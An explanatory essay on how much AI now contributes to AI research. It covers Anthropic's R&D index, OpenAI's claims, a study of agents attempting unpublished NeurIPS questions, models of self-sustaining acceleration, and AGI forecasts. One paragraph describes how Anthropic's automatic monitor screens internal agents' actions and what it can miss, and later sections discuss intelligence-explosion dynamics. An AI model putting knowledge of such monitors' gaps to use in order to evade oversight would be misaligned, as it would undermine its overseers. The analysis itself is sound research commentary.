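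In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, though none was at AL5.

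That is a very fast change in how people at Anthropic work, but the gain in speed could be modest. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, the whole process would be 1.35 times faster. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if Claude leads many jobs that nobody would otherwise have done.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of a standard method. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its employees', which may soon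 allow outsiders to check such figures.

Alongside the index, Anthropic published figures on how it monitors its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, while people reviewed about 50 high-priority cases a week. However, this monitoring is for dangerous behaviour, so it could miss an agent drawing the wrong conclusion from an experiment.

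Staff surveys suggest larger gains. Anthropic researchers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. These findings are compatible because labour is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay accounts for about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has that weight and σ is 1, making researchers four times as productive raises research output by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

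The surveys may also be wrong, as METR's first trial with programmers showed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. But it also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

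OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. More than half of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed human help. If that was still true in October, when the agents succeeded on 35% of such tasks, they completed fewer than 18% of the tasks without help.

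The company also said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. That would be a real contribution to AI research, but outsiders have little evidence to judge the claim. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 81-page document describing the models' capabilities and risks doesn't mention this work.

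Naam thinks OpenAI's own data undercut the idea that research is accelerating rapidly. He reads the company's chart of agents' success on real research tasks as flat, even though newer models score much higher on benchmarks. If he is right, most of the benchmark gain did not carry over to researchers' work. But people tend to give better agents harder tasks, so the success rate could stay flat even as agents improve. OpenAI could settle this by running its new models on a fixed set of old tasks.

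### When agents had to answer an open question

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do research that has no score to optimise. They gave agents the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data that no longer resembles what it was built for. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the researchers who wrote the papers could judge the agents' work in detail.

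Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional money for computing. It could search the web, run experiments and delegate work to other agents. The original authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the study, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

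The agents' judgement was much worse. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no good detector of that kind was possible. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and in about 15 rounds of this self-review, those systems never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats rather than trying something new. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

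A better model or scaffold might have done better, so the team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent used real-world data, which the first had mostly avoided. But its experiments were also too small, it made no new contribution, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

Two projects are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They released the reviews and much of the other evidence so that people who disagree with the team's interpretation can check it.

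A more important limitation is that no human researcher attempted the same questions under the six-day deadline. The original authors took months, so the results don't show how far the agents fall short of a person given the same time. Extra time alone probably wouldn't have fixed the agents' papers, though, since the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, and the agents left resources unused. The tested models are also no longer the best available. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research, so the team couldn't test it properly.

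AI companies may not need agents to do this kind of research. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster. If laboratories can make most of their progress by improving measurable scores, agents' poor judgement about open questions will matter less. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on each kind of work.

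Training could also improve agents' judgement if AI reviewers could reliably recognise good research. The study can't show whether they can, because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

### When AI progress would sustain its own acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI would keep accelerating its own progress even if laboratories added no researchers or computing power. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find still better algorithms. They measure algorithmic efficiency by the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, and capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index.

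The acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (research gain per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1

Here a unit of efficiency is an increase by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the condition as follows:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort has gone with about 1% more efficiency. The return to research is therefore about 1.
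2. Raising efficiency by 1% adds about 0.065 points to the index, or 6.5 points per unit.
3. Those 0.065 points must in turn raise research effort by at least 1%. A full point must therefore raise it by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

They estimate that productivity has actually risen by about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers later reported is right, each point raised productivity by 4^(1/16) − 1, or 9%. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

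The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it covers people's work rather than the whole research process. If labour again counts for a third of research effort, the 9% gain per point falls to about 3%.

But the gain per point could have risen recently even if the average over all 16 points is low. If AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, the gain would average 6% per point at first and then 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, and they think the loop is already getting stronger.

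The threshold is uncertain too. The economists assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate that the whole process of building a model becomes ten times more efficient each year. If that estimate is right and research effort grows at the same rate as before, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below their 9% estimate. Their conclusion that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration is reasonable, but it depends on numbers that only the laboratories could determine. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for each possible bottleneck wasn't overwhelming.

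*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that AI progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and that a self-amplifying loop can begin before anyone notices an acceleration. If companies share improvements, the industry as a whole can also enter such a loop when no single company has done so on its own.

The time each cycle of improvement takes also limits how fast capability can grow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the most extreme scenario, in which capability grows towards infinity by a fixed date. This requires the cycle time to shrink rapidly towards zero. Progress could still be faster than exponential if the cycle time doesn't shrink this way.

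An acceleration could also end early or be limited to certain skills. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, agents can make it at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think that, at first, self-sustaining progress is more likely in work that computers can check, such as software and mathematics. An agent might become far better at optimising training code but hardly any better at handling customers' refunds.

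*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody gets good at most jobs without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise them. It adds that simulations wouldn't solve the problem, because automated researchers couldn't judge success at work they didn't yet understand. But Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that agents pursuing better benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples while in use. Agents using them could learn each job by doing it.

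### Mathematics and medicine

Mathematics has few of these bottlenecks. A mathematician needs no laboratory or patients, and a computer can check a proof written in Lean. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems. In October 2026, the company published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

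Even when a Lean proof is valid, people still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims and decide whether the result is interesting enough to build on. A mathematician who needed a week to read each manuscript would take about 14 years to read all 722. Agents may therefore produce proofs much faster than mathematicians can absorb them, although a proof that answers a well-known question is useful straight away.

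In medicine, testing usually takes much longer than design. Moderna settled on the genetic sequence for its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, after a trial with about 30,000 participants. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 11 months.

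AI could do more by choosing better drugs to test. About nine in ten candidates that enter human trials never reach patients. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if each trial took as long as before. Thinking would replace experiments here, as in the lower rows of the table. Confirming the improvement would take years, because only the trials can show whether AI chose well.

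### What the forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, which it defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's revised time horizons and results from new models. His forecast therefore depends partly on whether METR's tasks resemble real engineering, and Naam disputes that they do.

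The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), gets much later dates for a much harder milestone. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The experts put the chance of arrival before 2100 at 80%, so their answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

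These forecasts are 22 years apart, but both could be correct. A laboratory might prefer its agents to its engineers in 2028 even if the best teachers and managers still outperform AI decades later. The disagreement is over how quickly the first milestone would lead to the second. People who expect a quick transition think automated research will overcome agents' other weaknesses, while those who expect a slow one think the need for experiments, data and practice will slow progress. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

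In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that one broad measure of AI progress, which combines computing power and better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028.

Sceptical forecasts have already underestimated how quickly test scores would rise. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, reports that AI systems now take only months to saturate tests meant to last for years. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The predictions collected by Kirgis and colleagues show that doubts about whether agents could handle the engineering side of research have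 also held up poorly.

Forecasts of slow progress in research itself haven't been proven wrong in the same way, and some optimistic ones have been wrong. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Anthropic reported that AI was writing just over 80% of the company's code.
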